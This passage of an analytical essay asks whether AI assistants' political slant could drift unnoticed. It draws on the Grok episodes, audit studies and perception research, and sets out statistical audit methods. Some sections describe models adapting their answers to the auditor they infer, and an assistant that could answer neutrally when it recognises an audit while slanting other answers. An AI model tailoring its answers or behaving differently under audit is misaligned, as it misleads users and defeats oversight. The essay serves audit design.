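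For four of the five configurations, *D* rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points between a gap of one day and a gap of 25, on a scale from −5 to +5. At 25 days, it was between 0.46 and 0.62. Most pairs of different models differed more than that on the same day, by 0.67 to 0.88 points. *D* also doesn't show the direction of a change, because a move from 2 to 3 counts the same as a move from 3 to 2.

Mistral's curve rose much more steeply, from 0.67 to about 1.0. Most of the rise came from a single change on 27 September, the fifteenth day, although the curve looked like steady drift. The average rose with the gap between days because a larger share of the comparisons were between the old system and the new one. Only one of the 29 pairs of neighbouring days fell on opposite sides of the change, compared with all five pairs of days 25 apart.

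Temporary changes can also be mistaken for lasting ones. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe AI Watchman, their system for asking models about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 began refusing more prompts about abortion. A week later, its refusals were back to their usual level. A researcher who tested GPT-5 only once in August and once during the increase could have wrongly reported a lasting shift. Metaxa and Engler say their data can't prove what caused the change.

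Answers that change in steps may still be drifting, since incremental slant also builds in steps. Researchers need results from many releases to see whether the steps keep going in the same direction, as they would under drift.

### Grok's repeated adjustments

The New York Times tested Grok with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder, the reporters questioned Grok through its API and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This let them recreate earlier behaviour, but it mainly shows the effect of the prompts and may miss changes xAI made to the underlying model.

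When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the prompt of 16 May 2025 declined to decide without "neutral statistics". In June, Grok told an X user that violence from right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier, and Musk promised to fix it. With the prompt of 6 July, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Its answer about gender changed faster. On 8 July it said the number of genders was potentially infinite, and by 11 July it said there were only two.

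By 11 July, at least 21 of the 41 answers had moved to the right and around 14 to the left. According to FlowingData, the rightward moves were especially common on government and the economy, while most of the leftward ones concerned social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Averaging the answers would have hidden much of this movement, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

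The Times also tested a business version without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the tilt came largely from the system prompt. Brookings instead considers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, the most likely cause. Its main example is Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, which changed from misinformation to low birth rates a day after Musk complained. A prompt change could explain such a quick turnaround at least as well.

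Grok's political answers shifted in a series of visible jumps in July 2025. xAI changed the published instructions several times within ten days, and users complained almost at once. Someone who plotted only the results for May and 11 July could mistake these jumps for a steady drift.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, compared releases over a longer period, testing Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. His scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. With each model, he held 50 conversations per political identity. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 0, the most anti-abortion position, to 10.

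Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed twice, and then it gave the answer the user seemed to want. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 took positions more readily, but it no longer agreed with liberals. Its answers to them averaged 4.7, 4.6 and 3.9 over the three turns. It still accommodated conservatives, and its answers averaged 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong ones.

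Almost none of this is visible in the overall average. When Timoneda counted refusals as a neutral 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. A slant can evidently change a lot for some users while the overall average stays close to the centre.

Two versions are not enough to show whether the change was gradual. Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 came between them, so the whole change could have happened in one release or built up over several. The comparison also covers only abortion, and Timoneda took the February conversations from an archive that was not part of his preregistered study. He can't test Grok 3 further because xAI no longer makes it available. He notes that the direction of the change fits Musk's public statements, but that outsiders can't observe whether xAI intended it.

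### Three explanations for the same curve

If a left-leaning assistant moves to the right over several releases, someone may be steering it on purpose, the shift may be a side effect of training, or the provider may be correcting an earlier tilt. In principle, each explanation implies different predictions.

| | Intended steering | Side effect of training | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Toward the actor's side | Varies, unless the same cause recurs | Toward what the provider considers neutral |
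| End point | May pass the centre and continue | None in particular | Slows down near the centre |
| Topics | Those the actor cares about | May include subjects unrelated to politics | Any tilted topic, whether the tilt is left or right |
| Timing | Any release, including a new prompt | Mainly new or retrained models | Any release, including a new prompt |

Some invented numbers show why a short series can't separate steering from correction. Take an assistant that starts at −3 on an economic scale like that of the Political Compass. A steering actor moves it 0.3 points to the right with each release, while a provider correcting a tilt removes a tenth of what remains. After *n* releases, the positions are:

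- steering: −3 + 0.3*n*
- correction: −3 × 0.9*ⁿ*

After three releases, the steered assistant is at −2.10 and the corrected one is at about −2.19. Changing the language alone moved GPT-3.5 by more than ten times that gap. The two assistants become easy to distinguish only after many releases. After 15, the steered assistant is at +1.5, well to the right of centre, and the corrected one is at −0.62, still slightly left.

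Chance can produce what looks like the start of a trend. If each release is equally likely to move an assistant left or right, three moves to the right in a row will happen one time in eight. Aksoy and colleagues compared four models, so they observed only three steps. Their 4,000 answers are good evidence that the models differ, but more answers from the same four models would not show whether the trend will continue.

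However, side effects can be systematic. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests. The tuned versions were further left in all three families of openly available models tested. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces most of a model's stances to supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good answers. A company could therefore shift an assistant's politics while trying only to make it more helpful.

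A model's size may also affect its political slant. *Large Means Left* (2025) used an official voting quiz to compare models with German political parties and found a left-leaning bias that was stronger in larger models. *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect in its tuned open models, so the pattern may depend on the models or the test.

These known side effects would mostly push assistants to the left as companies made them larger and trained them further, so they don't readily explain the rightward shift in *Changing Tunes*. More hedging could explain it if the answers began left of centre, but nobody has shown that hedging accounts for the whole shift.

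Changes between generations are also common outside politics. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 36,000 decisions, neighbouring generations differed much more than they would have without drift. This makes an accidental political shift more plausible, though the study measured the size of the changes, not whether they continued in one direction.

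There is also a good case that drift to the right comes from companies correcting a left lean in their models. Metaxa and Engler cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that they want their models to be even-handed or free of political bias. The lower bias scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 models are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show whether the bias that was reduced was left or right.

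People can even describe the same change as either correction or steering. Musk calls Grok too "woke" and describes his changes as fixes, while xAI says Grok is committed to neutrality. Brookings points out that neutrality has no generally accepted definition. Two people could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about whether xAI had corrected Grok or slanted it. A useful test is whether a provider also fixes answers that lean toward its own side.

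Researchers can't yet answer these questions from the published data, which cover only a few releases and include little about why the provider made each change. RC Trust (2026), the research centre where two of the Aksoy study's authors work, notes that companies rarely document updates in detail. Grok's shift in July 2025 was unusual because Musk had said what he wanted and xAI had published the instructions. Researchers couldn't have told from the scores alone whether the shift was intended.

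### Has anyone documented slow, secret steering?

Neither these audits nor the reporting on Grok documents a slant that was covert, deliberate and gradual. The Grok changes of 2025 were deliberate but abrupt and largely public. The later change between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 was easy to miss, but its cause is unknown and it may have happened in a single release. *Changing Tunes* found small movements over several months, with no evidence that anyone planned them.

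This does not show that slow steering has never happened. A careful actor would leave much the same record as the one in *Changing Tunes*, with small shifts that often coincide with new versions and have several innocent explanations. To document such a case, investigators would need stored answers from many releases and proof of intent, such as internal messages, training instructions or an employee's testimony. Outside auditors can collect the answers, but they would normally need a leak, a court order or the company's cooperation to get proof of intent.

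## Do users notice slow change?

The argument for slow drift depends on users missing it because each step is too small to attract attention. Small steps do make a change harder to notice, since a user has to compare today's answer with one she remembers. But she can also find today's answer one-sided without recalling any earlier one. Small steps don't hide the slant that has built up, unless her idea of what counts as one-sided has shifted with it.

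A frog in gradually heated water will get out, if it can, when the water becomes uncomfortable. The story that it sits there until it boils, which people often use to illustrate the danger of slow change, is false. The main experiments on people had more mixed results, and they used photographs, coloured dots and jars of coins, not AI assistants.

### Changes in plain view

*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) reports that people can miss slow changes even when they are looking for them. Participants looked at photographs in which they knew something would change, then clicked on where they thought it had happened. For one group, the change happened gradually over 12 seconds. A chimney might fade from a house, for example, or an object might change colour. Another group saw the original photograph, a blank screen for a quarter of a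 second and then the altered photograph. A control group saw the altered photograph replace the original instantly. The last group saw only one photograph of each pair and guessed what might change.

| Type of change | Instant swap | Swap with a blank screen | Gradual change | Guessing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| Colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

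The groups had only 9 to 13 people each. The gap between 57 and 64 per cent could easily be due to chance, while the one between 41 and 31 per cent only just passed the usual test of significance.

Some of the correct clicks were probably lucky. Suppose that people who missed a gradual colour change guessed as well as the guessing group. If *d* is the share of changes that people really saw, then

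0.31 = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.20,

which makes *d* about 0.14. On that assumption, people saw only about one in seven of the gradual colour changes, although the control group had found nearly all of them easy to spot.

This supports the claim that people miss slow change, but the blank-screen result is at least as relevant to assistants. An instant swap causes a flicker that draws the eye to the change, and a quarter of a second of grey removed most of that advantage. Users of an assistant may go weeks between answers on the same subject, so even an abrupt slant reaches them after a gap. Suddenness alone may therefore be less help in noticing a slant than the argument assumes. It would still help users who remember the earlier answer well, because a jump is a bigger difference to spot than one small step.

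Simons and his co-authors suggest that people who expect a gradual change rely on it to catch their eye, whereas those who expect a blank screen try harder to remember the first picture. One participant in a pilot study decided on her own to study the picture at the start, close her eyes until the change was over and then compare. A user could do something similar by saving an answer and repeating the question six months later, but few have any reason to. The evidence is also limited. *A novel semi automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, a later methods paper, notes that there is little research on gradual changes compared with sudden ones.

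### Can people's standards drift too?

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* that people's standards can shift with what they have recently seen. Participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, that share then fell in stages to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. This also happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they offered a reward for consistency.

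The same effect appeared with written material. Participants acting as members of an ethics board judged 240 proposals for scientific studies. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

If a slant grew, slanted answers would become more common rather than rarer. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with dots, in an experiment with 22 people. When the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, participants became less likely to call borderline dots blue. By analogy, someone who receives more and more slanted answers may come to regard only the most extreme ones as slanted.

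Research on visual search suggests the opposite. As Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain, people searching for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. If spotting slant is more like searching for a target, users should get better at it as slanted answers become more common. Experiments with dots and search displays can't show which comparison applies to slant in written text, such as a paragraph about immigration.

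The result that most challenges the argument is that the speed of change apparently didn't matter. In an experiment with 37 people, Levari's team reduced the share of blue dots in stages for some participants and all at once for others. Both groups' judgements shifted, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. Users might therefore also get used to an abrupt slant if the provider left it in place long enough.

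Something similar happens with weather. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion from the continental United States and compared each county's weekly temperatures with its averages for 1981–1990. Unusual temperatures prompted more tweets about weather, but the effect faded with repetition. Once a county had been unusually cold at the same time of year for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

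Their mood did not adapt in the same way. Extreme temperatures still made tweets on other subjects more negative after five to ten years of exposure, which Moore and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect. This suggests that a lack of complaints about an assistant shouldn't be taken as a lack of influence. But mood is different from opinion, and Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* notes that the study doesn't show whether the fading attention affects what people think about climate change. People also experience the weather every day, while many rarely ask an assistant about politics, so there is no reason to expect the same timescale.

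Suppose users judge answers against a moving standard, comparing each one with what the assistant would have told them three releases earlier. If an actor trying to steer them adds a tilt of size *T* in ten equal steps, one per release, the difference they see never exceeds 0.3*T*. If the actor adds it all at once, the difference is *T* for three releases and then zero. Gradual change therefore helps the actor avoid notice only among users whose threshold for noticing a difference lies between 0.3*T* and *T*. Users with a lower threshold would notice both versions, and those with a higher one would notice neither. If the tilt is mild, this range is narrow and may include few users.

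### A disputed experiment on small steps

The experiment that best matches the argument is no longer trusted by one of its co-authors. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars, each holding about $10 in pennies. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. They earned more for approving higher estimates but risked a fine if a random check found an approved estimate too far off.

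For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Both groups then judged the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent for the group that saw the jump.

In February 2025, Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he took part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it did not confirm the original results. The figures of 52 and 24 per cent are therefore not reliable evidence that people accept gradual change more readily.

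*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came abruptly than when they had first engaged in minor forms. This contradicts the usual slippery-slope account, but the experiments tested people's own conduct rather than what they notice in others, so they don't show whether users notice slow change in an assistant.

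Users of an assistant also face a harder task than the participants in the jar experiment, who could check every estimate against a picture. Someone who asks whether a rent cap would help her city usually has no equally clear reference for checking the answer.

### Why a changed answer is hard to recognise

Users rarely ask the same question twice. A woman who asks about rent caps in March, before a local vote, has little reason to ask again in September. If she does, she will probably word the question differently, and even the same wording can produce a slightly different answer, as Vasilyev's same-day runs showed. She may still have the old conversation in her account, but she would have to suspect a change before looking it up.

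Users who join during a gradual change never saw the earlier answers. Suppose that 5 per cent of users leave between releases and the same number of newcomers replace them. After ten releases, about 40 per cent of users (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will never have used the original version. If a provider instead introduces the whole slant at once, nearly everyone will have recently used the previous version. This gives slow drift an advantage that does not depend on the limits of human perception.

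The users who exposed Grok and GPT-4o in 2025 could mostly see that the new answers were wrong without having to remember earlier ones.

### Judging slant without a history

People can judge the slant of an answer without knowing what the assistant used to say. In their Stanford study, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans to judge the slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. The 10,007 participants, who did not know which model had written which answer, made 180,126 evaluations covering 30 political topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

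Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. People perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

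Respondents rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. They evidently didn't need xAI's description of its models or knowledge of earlier versions to form a view.

One answer in the study, generated by an Alibaba model, supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that executions allow no second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that the penalty deters crime. Users saw it as left-leaning, so an answer can seem partisan partly because of what it leaves out.

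But slant was easier to spot in this task than in ordinary use. The researchers asked people to look for it and showed them competing answers to compare. An omission is easier to notice when another answer includes the missing point. Ordinary users usually see only one answer and may not be thinking about bias. The study is good evidence that people can recognise slant when prompted, but weaker evidence that they would notice it unprompted.

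Hall points out that people may see a factually correct answer as biased and a neutral-sounding one as fair even if it is wrong. Someone trying to steer users could therefore keep the careful tone they trust while changing which facts the answer includes.

The study also can't show whether people notice change, because respondents did not follow any model from one version to the next. The results came out in May 2025, before xAI's changes to Grok that July. Repeating the survey after each release would show whether people's perceptions change as a model drifts, but Hall considered surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly.

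### How far could a drift go unnoticed?

Users can probably detect an assistant's slant once it seems partisan to them, even if it developed slowly, but they probably can't detect shifts within the range they find acceptable. The second claim is inferred from research on perception and from how people use assistants, rather than from an experiment with a drifting assistant.

Users may accept a wide range of slant, especially from an assistant that starts left of centre. If someone gradually moved it to the right, users would at first see it becoming more neutral. In the Stanford study, people trusted neutral answers more and were more willing to use the models that gave them. The early drift could therefore make the assistant more popular, and users might complain only after it had moved well past the centre.

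An abrupt slant can also stay within this range. A provider could move an assistant from slightly left of centre to slightly right of it in one release, and most users would have no earlier answer to compare. Making such a mild change gradually would do little more to keep users from noticing. Gradual change matters more when the final tilt is strong enough to seem partisan to someone seeing it for the first time. For that slant to go unnoticed, regular users would have to get used to it as it grew, and the experiments with dots suggest only that this is possible.

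New users would make such a drift harder to hide because, although they can't tell that the answers have changed, they haven't had years of slanted answers to get used to. A researcher could test the argument by comparing three groups. The first would use an assistant that became slanted in small steps, the second would use one that became slanted all at once, and the third would see only the final version. If the first group rated the final answers as fairer than the other two did, slow change would have shifted their standard.

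## Can auditors detect a drift that users miss?

Auditors can detect a drift whose steps are too small for any user to notice, but only if they choose the right comparison. They may miss it in a release-to-release comparison, where they test each release against the one just before it. The same drift can be obvious when they compare every later release with a frozen baseline, a fixed set of earlier answers.

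### The same drift, measured two ways

Suppose an auditor collects 400 answers to contested questions from each release of an assistant. She scores each answer from −1, entirely on one side, to +1, entirely on the other. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the average of 400 answers has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

0.4 / √400 = 0.02.

When she compares two releases, both averages have this error. The standard error of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a number called *z*. If nothing has changed, *z* is above 2 or below −2 about one time in 20, and above 2.8 or below −2.8 about one time in 200.

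Suppose someone tilts the assistant by 0.20. If the whole tilt arrives in one release, *z* is about 7, and the auditor would almost certainly detect it. If it arrives in 20 steps of 0.01, each release-to-release comparison gives a *z* of only about 0.35, which is indistinguishable from chance. She could approve all 20 releases, and the assistant would still end up tilted by 0.20.

If the auditor compares each release with a frozen baseline, the steps add up. After eight releases, the tilt is 0.08 and *z* is about 2.8, so she can detect the drift at 40 per cent of its full size. If she collects 1,600 answers from each release instead of 400, the standard errors halve and she needs only four releases.

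These are averages, so detection may come earlier or later by chance. At the eighth release, the measured *z* has about a 50 per cent chance of exceeding 2.8. By the twelfth, the chance is over 90 per cent. The auditor can improve her odds by asking the same questions at every release, because differences between the questions then cancel out.

Even an auditor who has compared only neighbouring releases may already have the evidence she needs. If *m*₀ is the average score of the original release and *m*₂₀ that of the twentieth, then

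(*m*₁ − *m*₀) + (*m*₂ − *m*₁) + … + (*m*₂₀ − *m*₁₉) = *m*₂₀ − *m*₀.

Twenty unremarkable differences therefore add up to a total with a *z* of about 7. This holds only if she measured each release once and used the same average when comparing it with the releases before and after it. If she collected new answers from both models for each comparison, the errors would accumulate, and the total would have a *z* of only about 1.6.

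A frozen baseline still exposes a drift made in smaller steps. With steps of 0.005, the drift takes 16 releases to reach a *z* of 2.8, but the tilt at that point is again 0.08. Even a patient actor who knew about the baseline would therefore have to settle for a milder slant to go unnoticed. If auditors compared each release only with the previous one, the slant could keep growing undetected as long as each step was small enough.

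### The cumulative sum chart

A *z* of 1.4 at one release is weak evidence of drift, but a series of results that all lean the same way is stronger evidence. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the whole series. Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, derives it from a plain running total of deviations from a target. A lasting shift makes this total climb steadily, but the total also wanders further and further from zero when nothing has changed.

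The chart solves this by subtracting a small allowance at each check and returning to zero whenever the total would become negative:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *x*ₖ − κ)

Here *x*ₖ is the deviation at release *k*, measured in standard errors, and κ is the allowance. The total starts at zero, and the auditor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, *h*. The best allowance is half the shift she wants to catch. For a shift of that size, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects it faster on average. That result applies to a sudden shift that stays the same size, so it is only a guide for a growing drift.

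If we assume κ = 0.5, *h* = 4, an exact baseline and no random noise, the deviation from the baseline is 0.01*k*/0.02, or 0.5*k*. In the release-to-release comparison, each deviation is still about 0.35.

| Release | Tilt so far | *z* against previous release | *z* against frozen baseline | CUSUM against previous release | CUSUM against frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
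| 2 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.77 | 0 | 5.0 (alarm) |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 0 | already past the limit |

The comparison with the frozen baseline triggers an alarm at the fifth release, when the assistant has only a quarter of its final slant. In the release-to-release comparison, the total stays at zero because each deviation of 0.35 is smaller than the allowance of 0.5. An abrupt slant of 0.20 would trigger an alarm immediately in either comparison.

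In this example, catching the drift three releases earlier more than halves the slant users receive. As before, exposure is the tilt multiplied by the number of intervals between releases. If the auditor relies on the simple test and the provider reverses the drift at the end of the eighth interval, users have received 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 8), or 0.36. If she uses a CUSUM and the provider reverses it at the end of the fifth, they have received 0.15. An abrupt slant of 0.20 that lasts one interval gives an exposure of 0.20, which is less than the drift delivers with the simple test but more than it delivers with a CUSUM.

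### False alarms

An auditor who makes enough comparisons will eventually find a change that isn't there. If she investigates every *z*-score beyond 2 in either direction, 20 independent comparisons of an unchanging assistant will produce at least one false alarm about 61 per cent of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.8 cuts this to about 10 per cent. But if she follows 50 topics over 20 releases, she makes 1,000 comparisons, and about five will exceed the higher threshold by chance.

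For a CUSUM, statisticians usually give the average number of checks before a false alarm. An approximation that Bourazas includes gives about 340 for the settings used here, or about 170 when watching for shifts in both directions. If auditors checked a single score with each ChatGPT release, at the recent pace of one every four weeks, they would get about one false alarm every 13 years. With 50 independent topics, they would get one every three or four releases.

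These figures assume that the errors at different checks are independent, but comparisons with the same baseline share its error. If the baseline average were 0.02 too low, every later release would seem to have a tilt of one standard error, and the chart would give an alarm at the ninth release even if the assistant had never changed. Bourazas similarly warns that in a chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 checks, a correlation of 0.5 between successive values reduces the interval to 38.

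A larger baseline reduces this problem. With 10,000 answers, its standard error would fall to 0.004. The auditor has to collect these answers only once, but she must do it while the provider still offers the original model. After an alarm, she can also ask the questions again before she publishes anything.

### Ordinary releases move the score too

The example so far assumes that only the steering actor moves the average. Tests of four open model lines in *The Moving Target* suggest this is unrealistic. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between neighbouring generations, while sampling error alone would have produced changes of about 2.2 points. The study used small models and benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety, so it doesn't show how much slant varies between releases of ChatGPT or Gemini.

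If ordinary updates make the slant score vary around a stable level with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard error of a comparison rises from 0.028 to 0.051. The drift then needs 15 releases instead of eight to reach a *z* of 2.8. Asking more questions helps only a little, because even with unlimited answers the auditor would need 12 releases.

The problem is worse if the random changes accumulate, with each release starting from where the last one ended. After 20 releases, they would typically have moved the assistant by 0.03 × √20, or about 0.13, in either direction. A deliberate tilt of 0.20 would be only 1.5 times as large, so the auditor could not confidently rule out chance. She could still show that the answers had moved, which is worth knowing even without proof of intent because users receive the slanted answers whatever the cause.

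### The assistant responds to the auditor

An assistant takes earlier messages into account, so the order of questions can affect its answers. A question about immigration might get a different answer after ten questions about crime than it would at the start of a chat. Auditors can avoid this by opening a new chat for every question. If they have to ask several questions in one chat, they can keep the order fixed or shuffle it many times and average the results.

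Controlling who seems to be asking is harder. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put three standard sets of political questions to six models from five developers. Some prompts contained only the question. In others, the asker first claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They checked whether each model's answers to 500 strongly partisan survey questions were closer to those of real Democrats or real Republicans.

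When the asker stated no identity, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. This rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass, scored here from −2 to +2, the Republican introduction moved GPT-5 from about −1.07 to +0.47. On the worked example's scale of −1 to +1, that shift would be 0.77, almost four times the entire tilt.

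A question with no introduction also gives a model clues about who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the more Democratic option 75 per cent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard audits partly measure how a model adapts to its guess about who is asking.

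Another possible explanation is that a model interprets "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but argue that it can't explain everything, because the models predicted that the asker would welcome a Democratic answer even when the prompt gave no identity. They also warn that a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect how it produces its answers.

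A constant bias of this kind doesn't matter to an auditor with a frozen baseline, because it cancels out when she subtracts one release's score from another's. But the comparison can mislead her if a release changes how much the assistant adapts to the person asking. Suppose a developer trains a model to be less sycophantic. If its earlier left-leaning answers were partly tailored to a presumed academic, its audit score could move to the right while its answers to most users stayed much the same. An audit could also miss a real change. Grok's answers on abortion changed greatly for liberal users between two versions, while the overall average hardly moved.

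Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's stated identity and reporting how the results change. An auditor could keep separate baselines for users who say they are progressive, users who say they are conservative and users who don't state an identity. At 400 answers per baseline, she would need 1,200 answers instead of 400, but she could detect a slant that reached only one group.

A steering actor might have the assistant answer neutrally when it recognises an audit, perhaps from multiple-choice questions, and slant its answers to everyone else. Ordinary, open-ended questions are harder to recognise as a test, and the Princeton election audit went further by using the accounts of real ChatGPT users.

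### A slant on only a few topics

An average over many topics can hide a strong slant on one of them. Suppose the 400 answers cover 20 topics equally and an actor tilts the answers on rent control by 0.20. The overall average moves by only 0.01, which gives a *z* of about 0.35 even against a frozen baseline. The auditor can look at rent control separately, but with 20 answers on it, *z* is still only about 1.6.

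If she collects 400 answers on each topic, *z* for rent control rises to about 7. Covering all 20 topics then takes 8,000 answers per release, and testing each one separately produces more false alarms. Testing only the topics that matter most at the time, such as those in an election campaign, would require fewer answers but leave the other topics unchecked.

No list of test questions covers every contested issue, and an actor who knows the list can slant only the answers to questions that aren't on it. Auditors can keep some of their questions secret, but they have to start asking them early, because a question first asked at the tenth release has no earlier answers to compare against.

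### A changing world and missing models

An assistant that searches the web may become more critical of a candidate after a scandal, even if the provider has changed nothing. Auditors can limit the effect of news by testing the model without web search or giving it a fixed document to work from. But these tests would miss a slant that the provider could introduce through retrieval.

Comparing providers helps auditors separate the causes of a drift. If one assistant moves by 0.08 while its rivals move by an average of 0.06 on the same questions, then news or another shared influence probably explains most of the change. Only the remaining 0.02 is specific to that assistant. Comparison can also expose a fault in the audit, and may have done so when Cen and colleagues saw two rival companies' models shift on the same day.

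However, providers can also move together for political reasons. Metaxa and Engler point out in a proposal for the think tank Carnegie that AI companies' choices reflect both their leaders' goals and the political climate. If several companies gave in to the same government pressure, subtracting their average movement would remove the slant auditors were looking for. Auditors should therefore report both the total change and the difference from rivals.

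Auditors can also lose access to older models. A researcher who becomes suspicious in 2027 usually can't test a closed model that its provider withdrew in 2026. Metaxa and Engler therefore want monitors to collect answers continuously, before anyone knows which ones will matter.

An auditor can't use stored answers to learn how an old model would have answered a new question, but if she later finds a better way to score slant, she can rescore the whole collection. Keeping the answers also protects her from changes in the grader. If an AI model scores the answers and its developer updates it along with the assistant, both might acquire the same tilt, and the scores would show no drift. She can avoid this by scoring old and new answers together with one fixed grader.

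To compare individual answers over time, auditors have to save each answer. *The Moving Target* reused its questions for every model but kept only totals, which rules out comparing individual answers later. With open models, auditors can also store the weights and question an old version whenever they like.

### Personal answers and the product people use

Many assistants now remember facts about users and details from earlier conversations. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in 2024, and Metaxa and Engler list Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Perplexity and xAI among the companies that followed. An auditor who starts every test with an empty account sees what a new user would see, which may differ from what someone with two years of conversations in her account gets.

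Auditors can create artificial users with different histories and ask the same questions from each account, or they can recruit volunteers. Neither method covers every combination of age, location, politics and past conversations. Volunteers' histories also grow between tests, so a change in the answers they get could come from new memories rather than a new release. Repeating the tests with unchanged artificial histories would separate these two causes, but only for the histories the auditors chose.

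Tests through an API can also miss other parts of the product. The filters and instructions around a model differ between services, and a phone may run a smaller model than the provider's computers. A well-designed API audit can therefore detect a drift in the model but miss one that comes from the app's system prompt.

### No agreed neutral point

Auditors can detect drift without agreeing on what a neutral answer is. The frozen baseline shows that an assistant has moved 0.08 toward one side, whether it started at −0.30 or at zero. But it doesn't show whether the assistant has become more or less slanted. If the assistant started at −0.30, the same shift could be the provider correcting an existing slant.

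According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic aims for political even-handedness, OpenAI emphasises objectivity, and Google has recently tended to present both sides. They also question whether neutrality is the right goal for the public. They cite some research finding that training models to be more truthful can make them lean left, so a politically "unbiased" model might be less accurate.

Measuring an assistant's distance from several reference points can make a result easier to interpret. Törnberg and Schimmel compared the models with the survey answers of both parties' supporters. With this method, an auditor could report that an assistant had moved closer to Republicans without claiming that either party, or the midpoint between them, was neutral. She would also have to keep the survey data fixed. If she updated it every year, the assistant could appear to move when only public opinion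 had changed.

A questionnaire can itself be slanted. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 statements in the Political Compass as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with any statement would score about 0.26 points to the right on their scale, regardless of its politics. If a new release agreed with statements less often, its score could move left even if its politics hadn't changed. Using equal numbers of left- and right-wing statements would prevent this.

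### What AI Watchman has found

AI Watchman, the repeated audit that Metaxa co-developed, addresses some of these problems. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe the system as it ran in summer 2025. They chose 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's research topics and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They then found 3,121 related Wikipedia pages and used a fixed version of each, so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

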